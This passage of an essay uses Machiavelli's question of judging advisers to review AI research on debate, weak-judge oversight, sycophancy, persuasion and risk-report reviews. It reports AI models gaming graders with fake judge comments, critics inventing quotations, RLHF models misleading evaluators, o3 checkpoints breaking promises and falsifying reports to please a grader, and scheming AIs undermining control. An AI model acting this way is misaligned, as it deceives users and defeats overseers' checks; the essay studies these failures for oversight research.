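Elasky and colleagues found two differences between the pairings where debate helped and those where it did not. In the successful pairings, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who saw only the solution. The judge also checked the critic's claims, for example by working through an input on which the critic said a program would fail. In the unsuccessful pairings, the critic was hardly better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised what the two sides had said. Because there were only five pairings, and two of them met neither condition, the experiment cannot show how much each condition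 matters.

A single critique did as well as a full exchange. Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time as judges who also read the rebuttals. Once the critic had named the input on which the program failed, the judge could test it, and later speeches rarely gave the judge anything new to test. The benefit came from the independent check. When the researchers added a second consultant on the programming tasks, the judge heard more argument in favour of solutions but still did worse than judges who heard a debate.

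### Checking the critic as well

Elasky and colleagues added mathematics problems when they rewrote their post *When does debate help a weak judge?* in June 2026, and debate then beat consultancy in five of eight pairings. In one of the new successes, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 on mathematics after a debate and 0.682 after a consultancy, but it scored 0.750 when it saw the solution with no speeches. The solver's advocacy had lowered the judge's accuracy, and adding a critic only brought it back almost to the level without speeches.

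The post also casts doubt on how carefully the judges checked. For the stronger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Cases the critic gets wrong are probably harder, which would explain some of the difference. But the researchers suspect that the judges were largely "rubber stamping" the critic's verdict, despite instructions to verify the solution themselves.

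Julian Michael, who had worked on the 2023 experiments, objected in the comments that this is not really adversarial debate, because the critic had no reason to deceive the judge, who could safely follow it whenever it was the better classifier. He also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate because it gives higher scores to judges who accept and reject in more equal numbers. The researchers answered that other measures gave the same result, including accuracy, which rose by 7.6 to 10.9 percentage points in the three successful pairings in the table.

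The first objection is more serious for Machiavelli's question. A prince who follows an honest second adviser gets better advice but may be no better at judging it. If the second adviser starts to lie, the prince's results will get worse, and he may not notice.

### Advisers that train against a critic

Debate can also improve advice before the principal hears it, if an adviser learns from many debates which answers survive criticism. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its solutions, and the researchers used the judge's approval as the reward. They knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

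When the judge saw only the solution, the judge's approval kept rising, but the solver's accuracy eventually fell. The solver had learned tricks such as inserting comments that seemed to come from the judge. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that saw the solution and wrote a short criticism. The critic received less reward the more the judge approved of the solution. With the critic, the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge's verdicts stayed about as accurate as before.

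The peak itself was only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without a critic. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45.

The steadiness matters more than the two extra points, because someone who trains a model on questions without known answers can't tell when its accuracy peaks and so can't stop training then.

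The researchers had instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack nearly all of them because the training rewarded attacks. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, since the judge was biased towards length. A limit of 50 to 150 words stopped this, but it also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and others (2026), in which the solver became more accurate even as the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

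An adviser can thus give better advice even when the judge makes many mistakes. If correct solutions survive criticism somewhat more often than incorrect ones, the solver has a reason to get things right. Machiavelli held that necessity keeps advisers good, and the critic supplies a little of that necessity. This helps a principal who can have his adviser trained over thousands of debates, but a senator who hears a single debate about France still needs to judge that one correctly.

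The researchers then made the judge weaker by preventing it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its answer to fewer than fifty words. The critic began to bluff by inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply restored much of its lost accuracy, bringing it close to the level it had reached with the stronger judge and no reply.

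This seems to contradict the finding that rebuttals add nothing, but the critics had different incentives. The critic in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues gained nothing by lying, so a rebuttal had little to correct. A critic that has learned to win makes false accusations, and the judge needs to hear them answered.

In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied a substitute for training that takes less compute. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write many answers to each of 28 questions, then selected the answers that a weaker judge rated highest. On programming problems, stricter selection raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Showing the judge a criticism of each answer prevented this drop in accuracy. Also selecting the most damaging criticisms made almost no further difference, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

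### How success falls as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how well weaker models can supervise stronger ones. They used Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games out of eleven. Each model had a general rating, based on how people rated its answers on a public website, and separate ratings for how well it supervised and how well it evaded supervision in four games.

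The researchers expected a player's skill at each game to rise with general ability only between a minimum and a ceiling. Below the minimum, small improvements don't help. A toddler who has learned a few more words, for example, still loses every game of chess. Players at the ceiling have no room to improve, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw.

In the debate game, two models argued for opposite answers and a third judged them. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters were no better at defeating the judge. This is encouraging, because each debater faced an opponent that could expose it. In another game, one model, the attacker, hid a harmful function in a program and a second model inspected it. Stronger attackers won more often, mostly because more of their altered programs still worked. They were no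 better at hiding the function in the programs that did work.

Engels and colleagues then estimated how often people could successfully supervise a very strong model through a chain, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed. With a total gap of 400 points and the best number of steps, the success rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games. The rates fell as the gap grew.

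A judge who tossed a coin would win half of the debates, whereas random play almost never wins the other games, so debate's success rate of 51.7% cannot be compared directly with their much lower rates. At this gap, the judge's verdict is barely more reliable than a coin toss. These estimates come from simple games played by older models that the researchers had told to deceive, so they do not establish 400 points as a general limit.

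### The least a judge must be able to do

The experiments count fairly clearly against the strong reading of Machiavelli, on which a principal must be able to produce good advice himself in order to judge it. When Elasky and colleagues asked the judges to solve the problems alone, Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles and Opus 4.5 solved 28.8%, yet both judged much better after a debate, with Gemini 3 Flash reaching a macro-F1 of 0.906. On the programming tasks, Qwen3-4B could solve 52% and gpt-oss-20B 59%, but debate did not help either judge.

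The tasks were different, and a proposed rule for a logic puzzle is easy to test on the puzzle's examples. Even so, the comparison shows that being able to find the answer is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning from a debate. The judges that benefited could test an objection. According to Elasky and colleagues, the weak judges mostly summarised the arguments, and when they did try to verify something, they made elementary arithmetic mistakes.

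Some of the necessary checks require no knowledge of the subject. When the critic in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues invented a quotation, the judge had the text of the problem and could have checked the quotation against it. The judge failed to do so because it had no room to reason, and a busy ruler may have the same handicap. A Venetian senator who knows nothing about war can still read the treaty to see whether it contains the clause that the French envoy mentions.

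Other checks require knowledge. A senator who cannot follow the French treasury's accounts cannot test claims about them, however many speeches he hears. The mathematics, programming and logic problems in these experiments all had verifiable answers. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell sound reasoning from plausible argument where no such answer exists.

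## Advice shaped to win the judge's approval

A court can fill with bad advice even if no counsellor is like Machiavelli's flatterer, who tells the prince what he likes to hear in the hope of gain. Suppose a prince sincerely wants the truth, keeps the counsellors whose advice seems sound to him and dismisses the others. If he cannot see every error, he will keep the counsellors whose errors he misses. A counsellor who believes everything he says may keep his place because he speaks confidently and cites many figures.

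Advice can be shaped to win a judge's approval whenever his approval decides which advice continues and the advice he approves of differs from good advice in ways he cannot see. This can happen with a council, with one adviser who learns from praise, or with an AI model whose developers reward the answers people like. Letting a few chosen men speak frankly, as Machiavelli recommended, does not prevent it, because a prince who rewards whatever he takes to be true will also reward mistakes that look true.

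### Two counsellors before one prince

Suppose the prince accepts all sound advice and catches 90% of plain errors, such as a sum that does not add up, but only 20% of errors backed by a coherent argument and plausible figures. Two counsellors each give him 100 pieces of advice.

| | First counsellor | Second counsellor |
|---|---|---|
| Sound advice | 60 | 50 |
| Plain errors | 30 | 10 |
| Well-presented errors | 10 | 40 |
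| Advice the prince accepts | 60 + 3 + 8 = 71 | 50 + 1 + 32 = 83 |
| Well-presented errors among accepted advice | 8 of 71 (11%) | 32 of 83 (39%) |

If the prince keeps the adviser whose proposals he accepts more often, he will keep the second one, who is right less often. He will also think he is getting better advice, because he now rejects 17 proposals in a hundred instead of 29.

The prince caught 29 of the ordinary adviser's 40 errors (73%), but only 17 of the 50 (34%) made by the adviser who had survived by pleasing him, even though he judged both in the same way. So a test of his judgement on ordinary advisers will overstate how well he judges advisers who have survived by pleasing him.

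An adviser who is still learning can make the prince more likely to accept his advice in two ways. Replacing a plain error with sound advice raises the chance of acceptance from 10% to 100%, a gain of 90 points. Presenting the error better raises it to 80%, a gain of 70. If better presentation takes less than seven ninths of the effort of correcting the error, he gains more approval for his effort by working on presentation. On easy questions, the right answer may take little effort to find, and seeking the prince's approval then improves the advice. On a question he cannot answer, he can improve only the presentation.

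If the prince learned to catch 60% of well-presented errors, presenting an error better would gain the adviser only 30 points. The adviser would then have reason to prefer it only if it took less than a third of the effort of being right.

### How wrong answers became more convincing

The numbers above are invented, but *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in two small language models. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way to train chatbots. People rate or compare answers, and developers build an automatic score that imitates those judgments, then adjust the model to score higher.

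One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers knew which outputs were correct.

| Task and source of the training score | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before → after | Judges' overall error rate, before → after |
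|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness hardly changed. In the first row, the judges did worse than a coin toss after the training.

The programming task shows how this happened. In a pilot study, the students had checked each program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. After training, its wrong programs could pass every test a student wrote, whereas the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first. The programs also became harder to read, so the students relied more on their tests. On the reading task, the earlier model sometimes switched from defending one answer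 to defending the other. The trained model kept to one answer and invented better evidence for it.

Nobody had designed the training to mislead people. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of approval, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the gap between approval and correctness caused the problem. The models were weak even for 2024, and judges with more time would presumably have caught more errors. But the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones and still judged them worse.

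### Learning what the grader wants

Those models learned tricks that suited particular judges. A courtier who serves several princes needs the more general skill of finding out what each one rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether training teaches AI models a similar skill. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, which aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. In such a run, an automatic *grader* scores the model's work.

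A model that aims to please the grader is hard to tell apart from one that aims to do what its developers intend, because the two behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. The researchers therefore gave the models false beliefs that separated the two aims. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents in which these preferences were reversed.

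Both copies then faced a programming task that they needed a certain tool to finish, but they had to promise a supervisor not to use the tool.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, but much less honest when it believed the opposite. A developer who saw only the 9% would have thought that training had made the model more honest. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

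The researchers also used harmless preferences, such as whether a program uses single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, developers and an invented European law. When the conflict did not involve the grader, their choices changed little over the run. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

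Højmark and colleagues explain the trend by selection. A model that aims for whatever the grader rewards scores as well as an honest one when the grader rewards what the developers want, and better when the grader makes a mistake, so training never penalises it for this. Adding more varied tasks may not help, because working out what the grader rewards succeeds in all of them. Later safety training may change this behaviour, so these versions of o3 are not evidence of how often the finished product does the same.

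Machiavelli's prince both appoints his counsellors and receives their advice. The user of an AI adviser usually only receives the advice, because the company that trained the adviser provides the grader. A user with excellent judgement may therefore receive advice that training has shaped to satisfy a much worse judge.

### Agreement that users reward

People's own preferences can also push an adviser towards flattery. AI researchers call a model's excessive agreement with its user *sycophancy*. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 AI models' answers to requests for personal advice with human answers, and found that the models endorsed the user's actions about 50% more often. It also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, all chosen because the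 forum had voted that the writer was at fault. On average, the models cleared the writer in 51% of these cases.

Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a real quarrel of their own with an AI model. They randomly assigned each person either a sycophantic model, which endorsed the person's behaviour, or one that did not. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right than the others did, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Nobody knows who was at fault in these quarrels, but because the models were randomly assigned, the difference in people's verdicts came from the adviser and not from the facts of the quarrel.

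Participants rated the sycophantic model's answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They mistook flattery for better advice, whereas Machiavelli's prince knows that courts are full of flatterers. A company that trains its model on such ratings, or keeps the version that brings users back, will select for flattery without intending to.

*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites similar evidence from Sharma and others (2026) on more serious cases. Users gave higher ratings to conversations that could lead them towards false beliefs, or towards actions contrary to their own values, than to conversations with an ordinary helpful assistant.

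### How far a conversation can move people

An adviser can win the judge's approval by flattering him with agreement or by changing his mind. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI's ability to change people's minds with that of the best human persuaders they could recruit. In the main experiments, people in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or AI persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something neutral.

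The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the policies themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and AI beat them by 4.6 points. Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm moved it by 6.9 points, and AI beat them by 5.9. When 43 of the debaters returned after two four-hour sessions of practice against the AI, it still beat them by 4.1 points.

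The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater. Its replies had averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The restriction also reduced the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of *accurate* claims did.

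Hackenburg and colleagues found that the share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with the listener's sense that the persuader had made things up. False claims were also associated with about as much persuasion as true ones. Such listeners hardly catch well-presented errors, so an adviser they reward for persuading them has little reason to check its facts.

People may also question an AI less than they would question a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which every participant argued with an AI, but some believed they were talking to a human. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in disputing it. The topics were matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. But if people also argue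 less with advice on facts, they give up one of their few ways of finding its errors.

Persuading people in an experiment does not always lead to influence outside it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

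Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot cannot force anyone to sit through an open argument. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects in experiments have not appeared in the real world. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that when they contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

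These results are less reassuring for someone who asks for advice. A voter can ignore a chatbot's politics, but a doge who asks his adviser whether Venice should join France has started the conversation himself. Even an effect that fades over several months may last long enough for him to sign the treaty. In another of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity straight after the conversation. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 7. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to give, but the charity had already received the first donations.

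### Whether persuasion favours the truth

An optimist can reply that persuasive skill also helps true claims, and may help them more because they have more evidence behind them. For example, AI models can talk people out of conspiracy theories. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that this still worked when people knew the AI meant to persuade them, when its answers were half as long, and when a single tailored message replaced the conversation. The effect weakened substantially only when the researchers told the AI to persuade without factual evidence and arguments.

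This shows that facts, or at least statements presented as facts, persuade. A test of whether truth has an advantage must give the false side an equally able advocate. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI that argued for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

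In the first experiment, the AI was free to lie. It raised people's belief in a theory by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered their belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between these effects could easily be due to chance. People also rated the AI's arguments higher when it defended the theory (4.11 out of 5) than when it argued against it (3.84). Training a model on those ratings would have rewarded the misleading version.

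The truth had some advantages. The AI changed belief by 40 points or more in 16% of people when it argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. People whose belief in a theory had grown ended up believing it less than at the start after a second conversation corrected the false claims. Far fewer people were willing to share a post supporting a theory online after hearing the case against it, while hearing the case for it had little effect. A prince who must defend his decision in public might be similarly careful, though nobody tested that.

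The truth had its largest advantage when Costello and colleagues told the AI to use only accurate arguments. The AI then raised belief in the theories by only 4.6 points when arguing for them, but still lowered it by 11 when arguing against them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to defend a theory, it failed to do so, and often argued against the theory instead. In the others, it could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. One newer model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to defend the theories even when allowed to invent evidence, while three models from other companies complied. True claims therefore did better mainly because of how developers had built or instructed the AI, and much less because listeners could recognise them as true.

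In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A senator who cannot check claims about the French treasury may be unable to tell persuasion from manipulation.

Even if truth had a real advantage in a single conversation, a judge could still favour the worse adviser. The prince with two counsellors accepted all sound advice and only 80% of well-presented errors, yet he kept the worse man. To show that persuasive power favours truth, researchers would need to train advisers to win a weak judge's approval, let them choose what to recommend, and check whether accuracy keeps rising with approval. The questions would need known answers that the judge could not look up, and the advisers would have to be free to lie.

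The training experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues come close to the case of advice shaped to win the judge's approval. In both, an unaided judge's approval kept rising when accuracy did not.

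## An AI adviser that exceeds its user in every relevant domain

A Venetian senator who knows little about armies or accounts can ask a general and a banker. Each knows more than he does about one subject, but he probably knows more than either about Venetian politics, and he can use that knowledge when he combines their advice. An AI adviser might know more than all three of them about all three subjects. The senator would then have no subject he knew better than his adviser to help him judge its advice.

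An adviser *exceeds* its user in a domain if, on the questions where they disagree, the adviser's sincere answer is more likely to be right than the user's. This definition concerns only ability. If the senator knew that such an adviser always told him what it thought was best for him, he could follow its advice without judging it. But he has to find out whether it does, and it is better than he is at every subject he might use to check.

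AI advisers are already better at software than many of their users. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public AI models can complete, about half the time, tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. It adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure, so even specialists are struggling to keep up.

### What the adviser might do better

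A user who knows fewer facts than the adviser can still reason about the facts the adviser provides. A merchant back from Paris may know far more about the French court than a senator does and yet draw foolish conclusions. The senator can take the merchant's facts and do the reasoning himself.

He can't do this if the adviser is also better at *assessing arguments*. Suppose he thinks he has found a gap in its case for the alliance. He has probably misunderstood something if the adviser is sincere, but the gap may be real if it isn't. He may not be able to tell which by studying the argument for longer, because the adviser is better at that too. This is a serious problem for the third reply to Machiavelli, since a debate ends with the user deciding which side has answered the other.

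*Choosing other advisers* is a separate skill. A patient who understands no medicine may be good at finding surgeons because she knows several nurses. An AI system that has studied every surgeon's results would be better at it. But if she lets the AI choose who checks its advice, it can pick people who will approve. She may do better to draw the checker by lot from a list the AI didn't compile. This makes her less likely to get the best checker, but the AI can't influence the draw.

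Finally, the adviser may be better at *predicting what the user will later endorse*, that is, what she will be glad to have done once she knows how it turned out. Most advice depends on this prediction, so "every relevant domain" has to include it. People are not especially good at making it for themselves, as Wentworth's refrigerator example suggests. An AI system with the records of a million knee patients could well predict better than the patient how she will feel about three months on crutches.

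But its success at such predictions can be misleading. Suppose nine out of ten patients later say they are glad of their choice, whether or not they had the operation. An adviser that tells everyone "you will be glad you had it" will be right 90% of the time, even if the operation is useless. The patient needs to know which choice would leave her better off, but she will experience only one of them. The adviser can also make its prediction come true by persuading her. AI systems are already more persuasive than trained debaters, and if the adviser reminds her every week how well the knee is doing, she may come to endorse an operation she would otherwise have regretted.

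The user still knows some things that the adviser doesn't. The adviser has to learn from her whether her knee hurts each morning, and she may not have mentioned other facts, such as the date of her daughter's wedding. Once she mentions them, the adviser can probably make better use of them than she can, but she can use a fact she keeps to herself to test the adviser. If she saw a builder damage a pipe and asks the adviser, which had access to the camera, what happened, she will recognize a false answer. She can do this only with questions whose answers she already knows, and only if the adviser doesn't suspect that she knows them.

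### A dishwasher, a stroke and an alliance

How far the three replies still hold depends on what the advice is about. Suppose such an AI adviser tells a householder to replace the pump in a dishwasher that won't drain, a patient to take a new drug for ten years to prevent a stroke, and the senator to support the French alliance.

| Advice | Checking the advice itself | Past results | Rival advisers |
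|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the pump | Needs a test she can do at home. Available: the machine drains or it doesn't | Needs earlier repairs whose results people saw. Available | Needs a rival who can name a fault she can look for. Available, but rarely worth the trouble |
| Take the drug | Needs a sign in her own body that the drug prevents strokes. Not available | Needs results from many similar patients, with and without the drug. Available only if somebody has run a trial | Needs evidence she can follow. Partly available: she can compare the numbers of strokes in a trial, but not tell whether it applies to her |
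| Join France | Needs an agreed standard of success and a way to test the predictions beforehand. Not available, though he may spot a plain flaw | Needs many similar decisions, and knowledge of how the alternatives would have gone. Not available; a record of forecasts is a partial substitute | Needs a dispute that ends in claims he can judge correctly. Available for some single flaws, but not for the king's intentions |

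The householder can see the water go down, just as Goldman's novice could feel the cold air from the air conditioner, but her test does not cover everything she cares about. The new pump may leak slowly under the floor, or the old one may only have needed cleaning. She can check for the leak by putting a sheet of newspaper under the machine, but only if she or someone else thinks of it.

The patient learns almost nothing from her own case about whether the drug works. Suppose that, if it works, it lowers her chance of a stroke over ten years from 10% to 7%. Ten years without a stroke would be 0.93/0.90 ≈ 1.03 times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't, so it would move even odds to about 1.03 to 1. By the same statistical standard as for forecasters, a trial would need about 1,100 people taking the drug and 1,100 not taking it, for the full ten years. Other people may have run such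 a trial for an old drug, but there won't be one for a treatment that no doctor has thought of, and an adviser that exceeds every doctor is most valuable when it recommends such a treatment.

The senator is worst off, because he can neither repeat the decision nor see how the alternative would have turned out. A rival adviser might still save him from a blunder by pointing out the danger of a stronger partner. But if the rival finds nothing to object to, the senator cannot tell whether the plan is sound or both advisers have missed or concealed the same flaw.

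The user might trust the adviser on diplomacy with France because it has correctly repaired a hundred dishwashers. This assumes that it is as able and as sincere in diplomacy as in dishwasher repair. An adviser that wanted to mislead him would have every reason to be honest about dishwashers, because he would discover a lie the same evening.

### Research that experiments can settle

AI developers face a practical version of the senator's problem when they use AI systems to work out how to make AI safe. In the fifth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether people could safely get AI systems to do alignment research as well as the best human experts do.

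Carlsmith separates two ways of judging a piece of work. To find out whether a textbook on string theory is accurate, someone can examine the book, which he calls *output-focused* evaluation. Or they can look at how it was produced, for instance by asking who the professors are and what their colleagues think of them, which he calls *process-focused* evaluation. With AI, process-focused evaluation mostly means finding out how a system behaves where people can check its work, and whether it will behave the same way where they can't. A senator who trusts the AI about France because of the dishwashers is relying on this second kind.

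He then sorts research by how people judge it. In the easiest kind, progress is measured by a number, such as how well a model predicts text. In what he calls normal science, people argue about what a result means but can run further experiments or check the mathematics. He thinks humans have a good record of judging such work, and a somewhat weaker one where experiments are difficult, as in economics. The hardest kind is *conceptual* research, for which neither experiments nor formal proofs are available. People think and argue about it without ever seeing the answer. His examples are philosophy, predictions about the distant future and some political debate, where people have long disagreed.

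Much alignment research is experimental, so Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about handing it to AI systems. These systems could then run many experiments on methods of supervising AI, including the methods people would need to judge conceptual alignment research.

He is less hopeful about work far beyond the judges. He writes that a large team of online workers probably could not assess a new result in string theory, even if the task were divided into small pieces and they could listen to AI systems debate it. Human string theorists might be no better able to judge the work of a superhuman AI. He is mostly optimistic about AI at the level of the best human experts, which exceeds most users but not every possible judge.

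One objection to Carlsmith's division is that an experiment can measure the wrong thing. Companies publish scores on tests of how well their models behave, but Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game those tests. Somebody still has to think hard about what a higher score means. Carlsmith can answer that what matters is whether a test could settle the question once somebody has raised it. Relativity took extraordinary thought to invent, but it made predictions that astronomers could check. A developer who suspects that a model is gaming one test can likewise design another. This is a good answer if somebody becomes suspicious, but it is less helpful when only the AI can see what is wrong with the test and it does not mention the problem.

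Experiments are also hard to use in preparing for the conceptual questions. To find out whether a method of supervision works, researchers need questions whose answers they know, and Carlsmith concedes that such answers are hard to come by in philosophy and politics. Researchers might test the method on physics and hope that it works elsewhere too, but they would again be inferring from one domain to a very different one, even if more carefully.

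The possibility of sabotage weakens this inference further. Carlsmith describes an AI system as *scheming* if it pursues power and deliberately undermines efforts to control it. Such a system could behave well in the experiments meant to predict its later behaviour. People would then have to rely on checking its work directly, which they can do best where experiments or proofs apply. Carlsmith would get work from a possible schemer only as a temporary measure. Developers would also need ways to make it do its best and to stop it from escaping or manipulating people.

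Even the decision to trust an AI researcher is partly conceptual in his sense, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of the risk, and waiting for a disaster to test that estimate would be reckless.

### What expert judges fell back on

In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, laypeople who questioned a single AI adviser did no better than chance. Experts with time and confidential documents should do much better. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has worked under those conditions several times to review Anthropic's claims about the danger from Anthropic's own models. Its reviewers were roughly in the senator's position, because they had to decide whether to believe a long argument about something they couldn't observe, although they were judging a company's statements about an AI system rather than advice from one.

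Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has 186 pages and covers three kinds of catastrophic risk, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post that explains it. One is that the models might have harmful aims of their own. Anthropic argued that its models probably can't do much harm covertly and are very unlikely to have severe hidden aims of a general kind, partly because earlier models had none that it knew of. It added that its safeguards would probably stop much of the remaining harm. It also listed ways it might be wrong, for instance if the models recognise tests more often than it believes.

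Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's review of this part, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in October 2026. They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk as of July was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of the safeguards or the models' training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

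The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing. The reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments, and none of these affected their conclusions.

Earlier reviews relied on similar grounds. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was low, partly because of experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4 could not do very much. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found several steps of the argument weak. The reviewers would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

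The experts were thus relying partly on a track record, as a novice would. A few weeks without an incident are good evidence against harm that would have shown by then, but little evidence that a model isn't waiting for a better opportunity. The argument from limited abilities was a good reason to trust the models of July 2026, but it gets weaker with every improvement and is no use to someone whose adviser exceeds them in every relevant domain.

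Tests of ability can also become too easy for the models they measure. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. The models had by then reached the top of most tests of how well they work on their own, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff who worked with them. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its argument.

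In November, METR had far more access, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence still had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to put it together. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low.

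The reviewers could still do part of a judge's work very well. They found weak steps, noticed where the private evidence was worse than the public evidence, and disagreed about a threshold, but they could not establish that no hidden danger remained. A user with less knowledge and no access to the documents would probably manage less.

### Asking another AI to check

The user could have a second, equally capable AI system check the advice. It would never get tired, and it could follow arguments that no human could. Anthropic's *Risk Report* includes a similar check, a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from its models.

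Asking a second system to check the adviser helps the user only if the series of checks ends in one that she has some independent reason to trust. If she can't judge the adviser, she can't judge an equally able checker either. She can ask a third system to check the second, but then she needs a reason to trust the third. If the series never ends, or if it loops back so that two systems vouch for each other, it gives her no reason to believe any of them.

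That last check can be much simpler than the adviser. The program that checks Lean proofs is tiny compared with Claude, and a sheet of newspaper is simpler still. Both work because the user trusts them independently of the adviser and because they directly test what she wants to know. For the French alliance, there may be no such check. A second AI system can examine the first one's reasoning about the king, but if both misread him, no test will show the mistake before the treaty takes effect.

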